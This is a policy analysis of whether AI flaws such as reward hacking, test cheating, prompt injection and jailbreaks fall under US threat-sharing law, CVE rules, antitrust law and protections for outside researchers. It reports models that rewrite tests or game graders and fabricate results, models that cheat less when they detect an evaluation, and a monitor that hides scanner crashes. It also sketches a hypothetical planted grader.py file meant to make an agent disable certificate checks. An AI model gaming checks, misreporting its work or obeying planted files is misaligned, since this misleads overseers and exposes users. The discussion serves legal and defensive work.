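A cybersecurity threat under the 2015 Act must be an action. Højmark and colleagues measured how a model would behave if it believed something different about its grader, so they did not show that the model had done anything to anyone's system. Breaking a promise to a supervisor would not qualify either, because it is not an effort to harm a system's security.

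The usual reward hack also does not defeat a security control. For example, a model might rewrite a unit test, a short program that checks whether a piece of code works, so that its broken code passes. This defeats quality control, but the test is not a security control as the U.S. Code uses the term, because it protects the buyer from bugs rather than attackers.

The simulated attacks by Hacker-Opus don't qualify either, for the same reasons as Anthropic's simulation of the Mythos 5 intrusion. They put no outside system at risk, and a willingness to attack is not in itself a security vulnerability.

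Some details in these studies can qualify even though the main findings do not. If METR told another evaluator exactly how Sol's submissions exposed the hidden tests, it would be describing a way to defeat a restriction on access to information. That restriction is plausibly a security control, so the description is plausibly an indicator. Sol's overall cheating rate is not an indicator, because it isn't needed to describe or identify the method.

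The remedies probably don't fit the definitions either. One is inoculation prompting, in which a developer tells the model during training that a particular cheat is allowed, so that it does not learn to associate cheating with misconduct. In the *Shallow Beliefs* experiments, this reduced the wider misalignment. Giving the same permission through invented documents did not, even though the model seemed to believe them. Another laboratory would benefit from knowing both results, but a training method aimed at a general tendency is probably not a defensive measure, because the tendency is neither a threat nor a security vulnerability.

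### A coding agent that ships insecure code

Suppose a company asks a coding agent to build a login page and supplies tests that check only whether registered users can get in. The agent writes a page that passes every test but admits anyone who enters a registered username, whatever the password.

This kind of gap is common. *SpecBench* (2026) measures it by giving agents one set of tests and hiding another that combines features in realistic ways. The reward hacking gap is the pass rate on the visible tests minus the pass rate on the hidden ones, so an agent that passes all the visible tests and 70 per cent of the hidden ones has a gap of 30 percentage points. Every model in the study could pass all the visible tests on every task, and the gap grew as tasks became more complex. Passing the visible tests is therefore weak evidence that the login page is safe. The gap does not measure insecurity,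 however, since a failed hidden test may reveal only a harmless bug.

The login page has a flaw as soon as the agent writes it without a password check. The flaw becomes eligible for a CVE identifier when the company makes the page publicly available as part of a product, and the identifier applies to that product. The flaw affects customers the same way whether a programmer or an agent left out the check, and the company can fix it by adding the check.

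If an agent makes the same mistake in products for 50 companies, each product should normally get its own identifier because its code was written separately. Readers of those records could not see the common cause unless the descriptions mentioned the agent. The agent could reasonably get its own identifier if it had a specific defect that its supplier could fix, such as a built-in template with no password check. A general habit of doing whatever passes the tests is much harder to describe as one flaw.

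The 2015 Act applies earlier, because a security vulnerability does not have to be in a released product. The company could share information about the flaw while the page was still an internal draft. If the company automatically accepts any code that passes its tests, that procedure can let a missing access check through. A warning about the procedure could qualify without mentioning the agent.

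### A monitor that reports false success

Companies also use models to check things, and models sometimes report work they have not done. In its GPT-5.6 system card, OpenAI acknowledges "instances of the model cheating on tasks and fabricating research results" (quoted in R&D World). In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) found that Claude Fable 5.2 took forbidden shortcuts in about 10 per cent of attempts on a set of tasks where cheating was tempting, compared with about 30 per cent for Opus 5.5. But some of the attempts that looked honest contained false statements about the numbers in the model's own code. peralice did the work in a couple of days and calls it very tentative.

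A product might use a model to run a malware scan on each new software package and report the result. If the scanner crashes and the model reports that the scan found nothing, the report is inaccurate. It affects security only when something acts on it, for example when the product automatically installs every package the model has cleared.

Even then, a numbering authority could treat an occasional false report as a miss by an imperfect detection technique, which rule 4.1.6 excludes. The case changes if an attacker can cause the false report. Suppose that any package above a certain size crashes the scanner and that the model usually covers up the crash. An attacker could then usually avoid detection by making the malware large enough. This is a specific, exploitable flaw in the monitoring product, and the supplier can fix it without changing the model by having the product read the scanner's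 error code directly. If a customer had assembled the system privately from a general-purpose model and a free scanner, there would be no public product to name and probably no identifier.

The attacker matters less under the 2015 Act. A malware monitor is a security control in the ordinary sense, and a tendency to hide crashes is an attribute of software that makes the control easier to defeat. The company could share that fact before anyone had worked out how to trigger a crash. This is the clearest case of a model's dishonesty fitting the statute, and it fits only because the model was monitoring for malware.

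### A tendency that an outsider can exploit

Højmark and colleagues publish a transcript in which an o3 checkpoint added irrelevant text processing to its code because a file in its workspace, grader.py, checked for it. In another, the user asked for an odd number, and the model gave an even one because a block of metadata indicated that the grader would reward even numbers. The researchers picked these examples for their clarity, so they don't show how common this behavior is.

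An attacker could try to exploit the same tendency by publishing a code library with a grader.py file that appears to award points for turning off certificate checks, which confirm that a program is connected to the right server. If a programmer asked an agent to add a feature to the library, the agent might read the file and produce a program that accepts forged certificates. This hypothetical attack would be a form of prompt injection, and perhaps hard to filter, because the file contains a scoring rule rather than an instruction.

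The tendency becomes a vulnerability once an outsider can use it to make a released agent act against its user's security. In most cases the affected product is the coding agent, because its supplier decides which files the model reads as guidance and which changes need a person's approval. The model is a better candidate if the attack works on one release of it in every agent that uses it but fails on other models in the same agents. An authority that still cannot decide should assign an identifier under rule 4.4.3. Under the 2015 Act, the file itself is clearly a method of exploiting a security vulnerability.

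The CVE definition sets no minimum success rate for an attack, whereas OpenAI's safety bounty requires it to work at least half the time. That threshold is a poor measure of the danger, because an attack that usually fails can still succeed if it reaches many agents. If a planted file works on one agent in ten, an attacker who reaches 30 agents has a 96 per cent chance of at least one success, assuming the attempts are independent.

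Reports of such flaws may become harder to check. When peralice added a line to the start of a task saying that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour, Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34 to 7 per cent. The older Fable 5.1's rate fell only from 57 to 53 per cent. A supplier that tries to reproduce a researcher's report in an obvious test environment might therefore see no cheating and reject a valid report.

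### Does it matter that the remedy is retraining?

Some people would exclude all such findings from security definitions because a developer has to retrain a model and cannot patch it. OpenAI's bounty terms of July 2024 excluded model safety issues because they "are not individual, discrete bugs that can be directly fixed". The terms made an exception for issues with a directly verifiable security impact on a covered service.

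The argument is wrong as a reading of the CVE rules, because the CVE Program does not require a flaw to have a fix, let alone a particular kind of fix, to receive an identifier. Retraining also produces a new version with a new name or number, which customers can adopt much as they adopt a software update. The update is more troublesome because the new model may behave differently in ways unrelated to the flaw, but large software upgrades have that drawback too.

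Retraining can also be quick. Wang and colleagues fully suppressed the misalignment caused by insecure code by fine-tuning the model on 200 harmless examples. Anthropic found that the biased reasoning behind its agents' intrusions had decreased across its production models, and thinks better training environments are the likely reason.

A better version of the argument is that nobody can be sure when retraining has worked. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* reports that blocking a certain pattern of internal activity during fine-tuning cut the rate of misaligned answers from 27.7 per cent to zero, but editing the weights afterwards left the disposition in place. Højmark and colleagues warn that training against bad behaviour may only teach a model what graders reward in that setting. Hacker-Opus passed ordinary alignment tests but would still attack real companies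 for a score. A CVE record should identify the versions in which a supplier has fixed the flaw. For a tendency like this one, the supplier could name the new version but would struggle to show that the tendency was gone.

Whether a failure needs retraining to fix is not a good test of whether it belongs in a security catalogue. The monitor that hides crashes and the agent that follows a planted scoring file both have security impacts, and their suppliers may be able to repair them with ordinary code. The GPT-4o that praised crime had no security impact, and it would not have been a vulnerability even if OpenAI could have fixed it with one line of code.

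## What legal protection does a company lose when it shares information the definition misses?

A laboratory that finds its model cheating on tests may want to warn its rivals or the government. The 2015 Act neither forbids nor protects warnings that fall outside its definitions, so ordinary privacy, contract and competition law applies. That law probably permits most such warnings, but it gives the laboratory much less certainty than the Act's protection would.

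### What the 2015 Act protects

Section 1503(c) of title 6 lets a company share cyber threat indicators and defensive measures for a cybersecurity purpose, even if another law would otherwise forbid it. This could matter for chatbots, because the Stored Communications Act, a 1986 federal privacy law, restricts when companies that carry or store people's messages may disclose the contents. The table lists the other main protections for companies that share indicators and defensive measures.

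| Protection | Section | When a company shares with another company | When it shares with the federal government |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immunity from suit | 1505(b) | Applies | Applies only through the process run by the Department of Homeland Security (DHS), with two exceptions |
| Antitrust exemption | 1503(e) | Applies | Does not arise |
| Exemption from public records laws | 1504(d)(3) | Does not arise | Applies through any channel |
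| Preserved privilege and trade secret protection | 1504(d)(1) | Does not apply | Applies through any channel |
| Limits on regulators' use | 1504(d)(5)(D) | Does not arise | Applies through any channel |

Section 1503(d)(4) adds a similar exemption from public records laws, and similar limits on regulators, for indicators that a company shares with state and local governments.

Immunity is the strongest of these protections. Under the U.S. Code's *Protection from liability* (2024), a court must promptly dismiss a claim against a private company for sharing or receiving an indicator in accordance with the Act. If a flaw in a chatbot leaks a hospital's records, this immunity covers the developer's warning to other companies, but the hospital can still sue over the leak.

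A company that shares information with the federal government must use the DHS process, which CISA operates, to keep its immunity. The exceptions are follow-up conversations about an indicator the company has already shared, and a regulated company's communications with its federal regulator about a threat. A company that calls an FBI agent instead keeps the other federal protections but loses the immunity.

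The antitrust exemption covers private companies that exchange indicators or defensive measures, or that help one another prevent, investigate or mitigate a cybersecurity threat. It does not permit them to fix prices or to exchange customer lists or plans for future competition.

Privilege keeps a company's confidential communications with its lawyers out of court. The Act preserves privilege only for information shared with the federal government. A laboratory that sends a rival its lawyers' analysis of a flaw may therefore lose the privilege, even if the flaw is an indicator. Regulators may not use an indicator to take enforcement action against a company's lawful activities, but they may draw on it when they write rules about the security of information systems.

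### Personal information in chat transcripts

Before a company shares an indicator, section 1503(d)(2) requires it to remove any information that it knows at the time to be personal information about a specific individual or to identify one, unless that information is directly related to a cybersecurity threat. The company can either review the indicator and remove the information itself or use a technical tool set up to do so.

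This is fairly easy with conventional indicators. A file hash contains no names. The guidance from DHS and the Department of Justice treats a phishing email's sender address, malicious link and attachment as related to the threat, but usually not the recipients' names.

Personal information is much harder to remove from a chat transcript. Suppose an attacker hides instructions in an email, and an office assistant follows them while summarising an employee's inbox. The hidden instructions are the indicator, but the transcript may also contain the employee's question about a colleague's sick leave, a dozen unrelated emails and the assistant's summary of them. A tool that deletes names and telephone numbers will miss a phrase like "the only surgeon at our clinic", which identifies someone without naming them. The duty covers only what the company knows to be personal, so missing such a phrase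 is not necessarily a breach, but a human reviewer who reads and understands the phrase does know that it is personal.

Usually the best solution is to share less. The laboratory can extract the hidden instructions and describe the rest in a sentence. It might also share hashed prompts, so that a rival could check whether it had received the same prompt without reading anyone's conversation. The Center for a New American Security, a think tank, has identified hashed prompts as useful against companies that copy models, according to Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration*. However, hashing works only against attackers who reuse their text exactly.

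The Act's duty to remove personal information does not apply to material that isn't an indicator, but this doesn't help the company because it also loses the Act's permission to share despite other laws. It must therefore comply in full with privacy statutes, its own privacy policy and its contracts with customers. The Act also does not override foreign law, such as the European Union's data protection rules, when the transcripts come from users abroad.

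### CISA's playbook for AI

In its January 2025 *AI Cybersecurity Collaboration Playbook*, CISA asks AI developers, providers and adopters to share information voluntarily through the Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative (JCDC), its partnership with industry and other governments. CISA's *AI Cybersecurity Collaboration Playbook Fact Sheet* (2025) explains that the 2015 Act covers AI-related information only if it qualifies as a cyber threat indicator or defensive measure. The Act therefore treats AI-related information the same as any other information.

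CISA also excludes "AI safety topics" from the playbook, meaning risks to human life, health, property or the environment, along with fairness and ethics. It tells companies to handle safety risks through their own procedures. The exclusion limits one voluntary programme and does not change the statute, but it means a developer that discovers a jailbreak for chemical weapons has no obvious place at CISA to report it.

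The reporting checklist includes some information that the Act may not protect. Network addresses, file hashes and adversarial prompts can all qualify as indicators. CISA wants the prompts together with the responses that show the attack succeeded, though the company would first have to remove unrelated personal information from those responses. The checklist also covers the model's architecture, its life-cycle phase and the estimated number of affected users, but an indicator includes only what is "necessary to describe or identify" the threat. The model's version will usually meet that test, because defenders need to know what to update, but its architecture often won't. CISA accepts incomplete checklists, so a cautious company can leave the doubtful entries blank.

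CISA also ties immunity to the DHS process, but it asks its partners to email the checklist to the JCDC, and the fact sheet leaves unclear whether that email counts as using the process. A company that wants immunity would be safer settling this with CISA before it sends anything sensitive.

### Four warnings from one laboratory

Suppose an AI lab wants to tell its rivals and the federal government about four problems: network addresses used to abuse its service, a prompt injection flaw that leaks customers' files, a jailbreak that produces advice on chemical weapons, and a model that cheats on tests. It sends its reports to the government through the DHS process.

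| Information | Protection under the 2015 Act | Main risks that remain |
|---|---|---|
| Addresses abusing the service | Full if the users are attacking a system; doubtful if they are only breaking the terms of service | A rival blocks innocent users who share an address |
| Prompt injection flaw | Full | Customers sue over the leak itself; the evidence contains their personal information |
| Jailbreak for chemical weapons advice | None | Regulators use the report; export controls apply to its contents |
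| Model that cheats on tests | None for the tendency | Rivals learn about release plans; regulators use the report |

Whether the addresses are protected depends on what the people behind them are doing. If those people are trying stolen passwords on customers' accounts, the addresses are ordinary indicators. If they are getting the chatbot to write fake restaurant reviews, nobody is attacking an information system, so the list is unprotected.

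Distillation is harder to classify. A company distils a rival's model by collecting large numbers of its answers and training another model on them. According to *Sens. Banks and Schiff Introduce Bill to Help American AI Companies* (Office of Senator Jim Banks, 2026), Chinese actors have reportedly used tens of thousands of fraudulent accounts to extract millions of interactions from US systems. A developer can argue that this is an unauthorised effort against the confidentiality of its model, and that the fraud is more than a breach of consumer terms. But the service would give each answer to any paying customer, which makes the loss of confidentiality harder to show.

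Michael Daniel leads the Cyber Threat Alliance, through which companies share threat intelligence. In Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026), he says there is a good argument that the present definitions cover much of what is needed for AI, but he would still like Congress to add terms for things like distillation.

The Act clearly covers the prompt injection flaw, the malicious text and a rule that blocks that text, as with the bug in the online shop. This coverage doesn't reduce the company's liability for releasing the flaw, or any duty it has to notify the customers whose files leaked.

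A company that shares information about the jailbreak gets no legal protection, because the safeguard the jailbreak defeats protects people rather than computers. If the company is warning a rival, the practical loss is probably small, because few people would have grounds to sue it for describing a jailbreak of its own model, and the description reveals nothing about prices or plans.

The loss matters more when the laboratory sends its report to the government. Anyone could request the report under the Freedom of Information Act, and the laboratory would have to rely on that law's exemption for confidential commercial information. An enforcement agency could use the report as evidence that the laboratory had made misleading claims about safety. If the report includes the weapons advice itself, the laboratory also has to consider export controls before sharing it with any foreign recipient.

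The 2015 Act lets the government use indicators to prevent a specific threat from a weapon of mass destruction. But this permission applies only to information that is already an indicator, so it does not make a warning about weapons advice an indicator. If the same jailbreak also produces working programs for breaking into networks, the laboratory should report those programs separately. They probably qualify as indicators, and combining them with the weapons warning in one document makes disputes more likely about which parts the Act protects.

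**The cheating model** is the most awkward of the four to discuss with rivals. An exact account of how the model reached hidden test files may be an indicator, but its general tendency to cheat is not. Unlike the jailbreak, the finding can reveal how the laboratory trains its models and how close the next one is to release. Competitors who regularly exchange such information may end up coordinating their releases, the kind of result antitrust law is meant to prevent.

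The laboratory can avoid a private exchange by publishing the finding, as OpenAI and Anthropic did with much of what they learned from the intrusions of 2026. Publishing is reasonable for a model's tendency to cheat, which is of little use to criminals, but it would be reckless for the chemical weapons jailbreak.

### The Frontier Model Forum's agreement

A contract is the main substitute for the Act's protection when the Act doesn't cover the information. In March 2025, all the members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry-supported non-profit, signed a voluntary agreement to share information about the risks of the most advanced models. The members are Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The Forum had spent about a year defining the agreement's scope with the members' experts and lawyers, according to its *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*.

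The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) describes three kinds of information that members may share:

- Vulnerabilities, weaknesses and exploitable flaws, with jailbreaks and data poisoning among the examples.
- Threats of unauthorised access to models or manipulation of them, including cyber threat indicators.
- Capabilities of concern, such as help with weapons of mass destruction, offensive hacking and "model autonomy".

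The agreement therefore covers the chemical weapons jailbreak, but its coverage of the cheating model is less clear. A tendency to cheat could count as a weakness that compromises a model's "intended functionality", but the Forum's examples of weaknesses concern attacks and attempts to bypass safeguards.

Members may use what they receive only for listed safety and security purposes, such as testing models, improving safeguards and planning for incidents. These limits protect trade secrets and reduce antitrust risk, because a company that may use a rival's information only to repair its filters may not use it to plan a product launch. Members have exchanged security vulnerabilities and repositories of jailbreaks, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities*.

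But a contract binds only the companies that sign it, so it cannot stop a customer from suing over a transcript or a regulator from using what it learns. Just Security points out that neither SpaceXAI nor any start-up is a member of the Forum. The government is not a party either, although the Forum is exploring ways to share information with it.

In *Testimony of Chris Meserole*, Meserole (2026), the Forum's executive director, told a House subcommittee that many developers have separate voluntary arrangements with federal bodies such as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Those arrangements leave some legal questions open, and Meserole asked for clearer guidance on what companies may share under antitrust and export control law, and on when information they volunteer to an agency might become public.

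### Ordinary antitrust law

Courts judge most exchanges of information between competitors under the "rule of reason", weighing the harm to competition against the benefits. But they may treat an agreement to restrict output as illegal without considering any justification. A laboratory that tells a rival about a jailbreak therefore takes much less legal risk than two laboratories that agree to release nothing until they have fixed it.

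In 2014 the Department of Justice and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) announced that they did not regard antitrust law as a roadblock to legitimate sharing of cybersecurity information, but they have issued nothing similar for the risks of AI models. In late 2024 they withdrew their general guidelines from 2000 on collaboration between competitors and were still working on a replacement in July 2026, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *The Prompt* (2026). A company can ask either agency for an opinion on a specific plan, but the answer often takes months (Just Security), which is too slow when a jailbreak is already circulating.

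Some lawyers think the companies exaggerate the problem. Miller's *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* argues that companies have more room for joint safety work than the debate suggests. In the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026), most of the antitrust experts who responded opposed a special exemption for AI safety, though many wanted guidance from the agencies. The Chamber had asked them about agreements to slow or coordinate the release of new capabilities. If existing law can deal with such agreements, it can presumably deal with a warning about a jailbreak.

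Guidance from federal agencies would not, however, bind private plaintiffs, who can claim three times their losses. *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026) reports that four subscribers to AI services sued these companies on 18 September 2026 over an alleged agreement to slow AI development. The complaint relies heavily on an essay by Anthropic's chief executive and the public replies of the other companies' leaders, so publication is not a complete defence if rivals seem to be agreeing on what to do next. The suit is not about sharing information, though, and the plaintiffs do not object to a company slowing down by itself.

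Companies cannot count on a sympathetic regulator either. Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield* reports that FTC chair Andrew Ferguson doubted the sincerity of AI companies that ask for both more safety regulation and antitrust exemptions.

### Has legal doubt stopped anyone from sharing?

Some evidence, mostly about distillation, suggests that antitrust concerns have limited what companies share. Meserole testified that the Forum's members had taken "a fairly conservative approach under antitrust law" even to discussing how to identify distillation, and had not discussed how to counter it, as quoted by Just Security. The testimony still describes limited discussion, and in April 2026 Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* reported that the three companies were sharing information through the Forum to detect distillation.

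The remaining evidence is weaker. Just Security reports that employees of leading developers, speaking off the record, often name their lawyers' antitrust concerns as a central reason for the lack of collaboration. It also quotes the Institute for Law & AI, which predicted in 2024 that cautious in-house lawyers were unlikely to allow much cooperation between ordinary employees. Its writers have an interest in the question because their organisation advised on the U.S. Senate's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026), a bill that would create an antitrust exemption for AI security risks. They acknowledge that competitive pressure and personal rivalries may also limit cooperation. A company that wants to keep a finding to itself can easily use legal concerns as an excuse.

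The explanation is still plausible, because the same thing happened in conventional security. In 2014, the federal agencies found that some companies hesitated to share threat information with competitors after lawyers warned them about antitrust law.

Nobody seems to have documented a case in which a company, for legal reasons, withheld a warning about a jailbreak, a poisoned model or a cheating model. Such a case would be hard to find, since the company would have to admit both the flaw and the decision to withhold the warning.

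The uncertain status of the 2015 Act is a partial test of how much legal protection matters. Daniel told Roll Call that information sharing had not seen "too much change" without a long-term renewal, but that the uncertainty had possibly discouraged new organisations from starting or expanding their sharing. This is one person's impression, and members of an established alliance can rely on existing contracts and habits. Most AI start-ups cannot, so the lack of clear protection is more likely to affect them than the Forum's six members.

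### Lapses, stopgaps and the Senate dispute

Since 2025, even information that clearly fits the definition has had only intermittent protection.

- **30 September 2025:** The Act's original term ended. A government shutdown began the next day, and the protections lapsed until Congress passed a stopgap on 12 November.
- **30 January 2026:** The stopgap ran out. The Act lapsed again for a few days, until Congress extended it in early February to the end of September.
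- **September 2026:** Another stopgap moved the expiry date to 11 December, as DiMolfetta (2026), in *Stopgap funding bill temporarily extends key cyber info-sharing law*, reported.
- **8 December 2026:** The House introduced a bill to fund the government through 19 March 2027, which includes a further extension of the Act, according to Matishak (2026), in *Major cyber info-sharing law would get a brief reprieve*. Without action by Congress, the Act expires on 11 December.

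Bureaucracy Times' *Congress Has Let the Government's Cyber Info-Sharing Law Lapse Twice* (2026) also counts two lapses, whereas Matishak writes of "a handful".

The Act has wide support. The Trump administration has repeatedly called for a multi-year renewal, and the House Homeland Security Committee voted unanimously to extend it through 2035. Thirty-five industry groups pressed Congress on 2 November 2026 to extend the protections, according to *Companies warn cyber threat sharing could suffer without new legal protections* (DiMolfetta, 2026). *Business groups mount fresh campaign for long-term renewal of information sharing law* (Starks, 2026) reported that the groups wanted a ten-year renewal in the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes.

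The main obstacle to a long renewal is Rand Paul, the Republican chair of the Senate Homeland Security Committee. Roll Call reports that Paul will support one only with an amendment to stop the government from pressing social media companies to restrict speech. His objection is unrelated to AI or the definition of an indicator. Gary Peters, the committee's senior Democrat, has sponsored two bills to extend the Act through fiscal year 2035, and accuses Paul of confusing the Act with the agency that shares its initials.

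The deadlock may ease in 2027, when Democrats take control of the Senate. Matishak expects Maggie Hassan, who co-sponsored Peters's original bill, to lead the committee. That bill would renew the Act without changes, so sharing information about the chemical weapons jailbreak and the cheating model would remain unprotected.

Information that companies shared before a lapse stays protected. Under section 1510(b), the Act's provisions continue to apply to actions that companies took while it was in force, and to information obtained through those actions. A warning sent on 10 December would keep its immunity and its exemption from public records laws, but one sent after a lapse would have neither, even if it concerned the same attack. If the Act lapsed during an investigation, a laboratory could have protection for the list of addresses it sent one week but not for the explanation it sent the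 next.

Congress can make a renewal retroactive, and one of Peters's bills would have done so for the 2025 gap. But a company deciding whether to send a warning during a lapse cannot know whether Congress will do so. The Forum's agreement does not depend on the Act, so its members can keep sharing under it during a lapse, but without the statutory immunity or antitrust exemption.

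## Are outside researchers protected when they test for flaws that are not security flaws?

The 2015 Act protects companies that share information about threats. Much of that information starts with outsiders, such as academics and freelance testers, who often have to break the rules of a model's owner to examine it. For example, testing whether a chatbot would help a poisoner requires asking it to, which the terms of service usually forbid. US authorities have gradually extended protections to outsiders who look for security flaws, but these protections mostly depend on the word "security", which describes the theft of a file much better than it describes a biased answer.

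### Three sources of legal risk

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), a federal law from 1986, makes it a crime to access a computer without authorisation or to exceed the access one has. Some victims can also sue. Every question to a hosted chatbot runs on the company's servers, so researchers who break the company's terms may worry that they are no longer authorised to use it. The Supreme Court made that outcome less likely in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), a case about a police officer who had searched a licence-plate database in return for money. The court held that people do not exceed their access merely by misusing information they are entitled to reach. It left open whether a contract can define the limits of access.

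Section 1201 of US copyright law forbids circumventing a technological measure, such as the encryption on a DVD, that "effectively controls access" to a copyrighted work. The software behind a chatbot is probably copyrighted, and a jailbreak gets around the chatbot's safeguards, so researchers have feared that this section applies to them.

The terms of service are a contract, and a company can enforce them without going to court by closing the researcher's account. The U.S. Copyright Office's *Section 1201 Rulemaking* (2024) describes two examples, neither of which involved a lawsuit. Midjourney, an image generator, repeatedly banned a researcher studying plagiarism in its output. The researcher opened two more accounts to finish the project and lost those too, without a refund. In the other example, a research team left Baidu's chatbot Ernie out of its main study of jailbreaks, partly because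 repeated failed attempts led to suspension.

### The Justice Department's 2022 policy

In May 2022 the Department of Justice told federal prosecutors not to charge people under the CFAA for good-faith security research. To qualify, a researcher must access a computer "solely" to test, investigate or correct a "security flaw or vulnerability". The researcher must also try to avoid harming anyone and use the findings mainly to promote the "security or safety" of that type of device or service, or of its users. HackerOne's *Safe Harbor*, which explains the promises companies on its bug bounty platform can make to researchers, uses the same definition.

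Safety matters only at the policy's last step. A study of whether a chatbot encourages self-harm promotes users' safety, but it doesn't obviously investigate a security flaw. The word "solely" also causes a problem for anyone who tests a product for both security flaws and other failures in one project. CyberScoop's *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support ‘good faith’ AI research* quotes Ilona Cohen, HackerOne's chief legal and policy officer, as saying that the policy had given security researchers a lot of clarity but "doesn't necessarily apply to all AI research".

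A lesser-known part of the policy may help AI researchers more. Prosecutors will also decline most cases that rest only on someone exceeding the access a contract allows, according to Jones Day's *Department of Justice Significantly Revises Policy on Charging CFAA Violations* (2022). This part does not depend on what the researcher was looking for, so it can cover someone who asks a chatbot forbidden questions from an ordinary account. Morrison Foerster's *Justice Department Revises Cyber Crime Charging Policy to Shield Good-Faith Security Research* links several of the policy's limits to the *Van Buren* ruling.

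The policy only instructs federal prosecutors. A defendant cannot rely on it in court, and it does not prevent civil suits, as legal experts warned in Krebs on Security (2022). States also have their own computer crime laws, which state prosecutors enforce separately.

The department does not appear to have withdrawn the policy or extended it to AI, although its website now marks the 2022 announcement as archived and possibly outdated. HackerOne had asked for guidance on AI systems, but CyberScoop reported in early 2026 that the company was going ahead with its own framework without it.

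### Why the Copyright Office refused an exemption for AI research

Every three years, the Librarian of Congress can grant temporary exemptions from section 1201 on the advice of the Register of Copyrights. One exemption already covers good-faith security research. In the round that ended in October 2024, a group of academics and the Hacking Policy Council, an industry group, asked for another to cover AI "trustworthiness" research, meaning tests for problems such as bias, discrimination, copyright infringement and harmful output.

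The Register recommended against it, mainly because the researchers probably did not need it. They had described three kinds of barrier on hosted AI services:

- **Accounts.** Some researchers open a new account after a ban. Most district courts that have considered the question have held that logging in with valid credentials is not circumvention, even if the user has no permission to use them. Breaking into the login system would be different.
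- **Rate limits**, which cap how many requests a user can send in a given time. A researcher who spaces out the requests is complying with the limit.
- **Safeguards.** A nearly infinite variety of prompts will pass a chatbot's filters, so the filters do not control access in the way that a password does. The system also processes a jailbreak prompt like any other prompt.

The reasoning about safeguards resembles the CVE Program's rule on inherently imperfect detection. In both cases, bypassing a filter does not have the legal or technical consequence that breaking a lock would, because a filter that clever wording can usually get past is too weak a barrier.

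The Copyright Office also found that the researchers' real difficulty was that companies control their own servers, so an exemption from copyright law would not have restored anyone's account. No supporter of the exemption gave a specific example of research abandoned because of section 1201. The Register thought an exemption might do harm by implying that the same conduct was illegal without one.

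This is reassuring for people who test chatbots by typing prompts, but it is one agency's view, based on what the agency called a thin record, and a court could disagree. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), which advises on these exemptions, agreed about accounts and rate limits but thought that using a jailbreak to extract a hidden system prompt would be circumvention. The Register's analysis also covered only hosted services. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *A Partial Win for AI Red Teaming from the Copyright Office* warns that section 1201 probably still forbids researchers from breaking encryption or digital rights management for purposes other than security.

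NTIA had suggested avoiding this result by reading "security flaw or vulnerability" in the existing exemption to include biased, discriminatory or infringing output. The Register declined because nobody had requested that expansion through the required procedure, the evidence might not have supported it, and the exemption applies only to devices that the researcher has lawfully acquired or has permission to test. These reasons are mostly procedural, so they do not establish that a biased answer can never be a security flaw, but researchers still have no official statement that it can be one.

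In the final rule, the Copyright Office renewed the security exemption and the Librarian urged Congress to address research on AI security and trustworthiness. In the next round, now under way, the Register intends to recommend renewing every existing exemption except the one for repairing medical devices, which will get a fuller review, according to the U.S. Copyright Office's *Tenth Triennial Section 1201 Proceeding, 2027 Cycle*. The Office has sorted the requests for new or wider exemptions into ten classes and set 7 December 2026 as the deadline for the first comments. Exemptions from this round will take effect in October 2027, so the 2024 refusal stands until then.

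### What AI vendors accept

Because the law leaves so much to the owner's permission, a vendor's disclosure policy matters a great deal to a researcher. Piao, Woods and Li (2025), in *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, studied the disclosure policies of 264 AI vendors. They took the companies from lists of AI products kept by Gartner, a market research firm, then looked for each company's policy on its website, on bug bounty platforms and through search engines. Two members of the team separately classified a sample of 100 passages about AI and agreed closely, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.82, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

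They found no channel for reporting flaws at 96 vendors (36 per cent). Only 48 (18 per cent) mentioned AI flaws in their policies. The table shows how often those policies accepted or refused some of the main types of AI flaw.

| Type of failure | Times accepted | Times refused |
|---|---|---|
| Access to data that the user should not see | 9 | 0 |
| Actions beyond the user's permissions | 8 | 0 |
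| Copying a model through its answers | 9 | 1 |
| Data poisoning | 6 | 1 |
| Prompt injection | 10 | 4 |
| Harmful or insecure output | 10 | 12 |
| Jailbreaking | 3 | 8 |
| Hallucination | 1 | 6 |

These numbers are small, and a vendor that refuses jailbreak reports in its security programme may accept them elsewhere. At the time of the study, eight vendors, including OpenAI and GitHub, sent reports about AI problems to a separate channel that offered no reward. Still, vendors readily accept failures described as breaking a security property and are much less consistent about those described only as bad content.

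The vendors gave mostly practical reasons for refusing. Eight wanted proof of real impact, seven regarded the behaviour as expected, and five objected that nobody could reproduce it reliably. Seven others refused every kind of AI report. Tripadvisor's refusal, from December 2018, was the earliest mention of AI that Piao and colleagues found in any of the policies.

Another 115 vendors had a reporting channel but had written nothing about AI. Some may still accept reports of AI flaws. Cursor, which makes a coding tool, has fixed a prompt injection flaw that let an attacker run code, although its policy did not mention AI. But a researcher cannot tell from such a policy whether the company allows or forbids testing for bias.

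Fewer companies promise not to take legal action than provide a reporting address. Such a promise appeared in 67 per cent of the policies that mentioned AI and 18 per cent of the rest. In total, about 54 companies made one, or one in five of the whole sample. Many of these promises protect only security research.

The study also compared the policies with 320 incidents involving these vendors from a public database. Discrimination, toxic content and misinformation made up about 41 per cent of the incidents, but only 5 per cent of vendors accepted reports of such problems. The true gap may be smaller, because the database relies heavily on news coverage, which is more likely to include embarrassing answers than leaks that were quietly repaired.

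Microsoft changed its AI policies more often than any other vendor in the study, so its early documents are a poor guide to its current practice. For example, it has replaced its 2023 severity classification for AI flaws with the current version, which gives harmful content no severity rating. A researcher who finds a dangerous answer in a Microsoft product therefore cannot cite the company's own scale as evidence of a security flaw.

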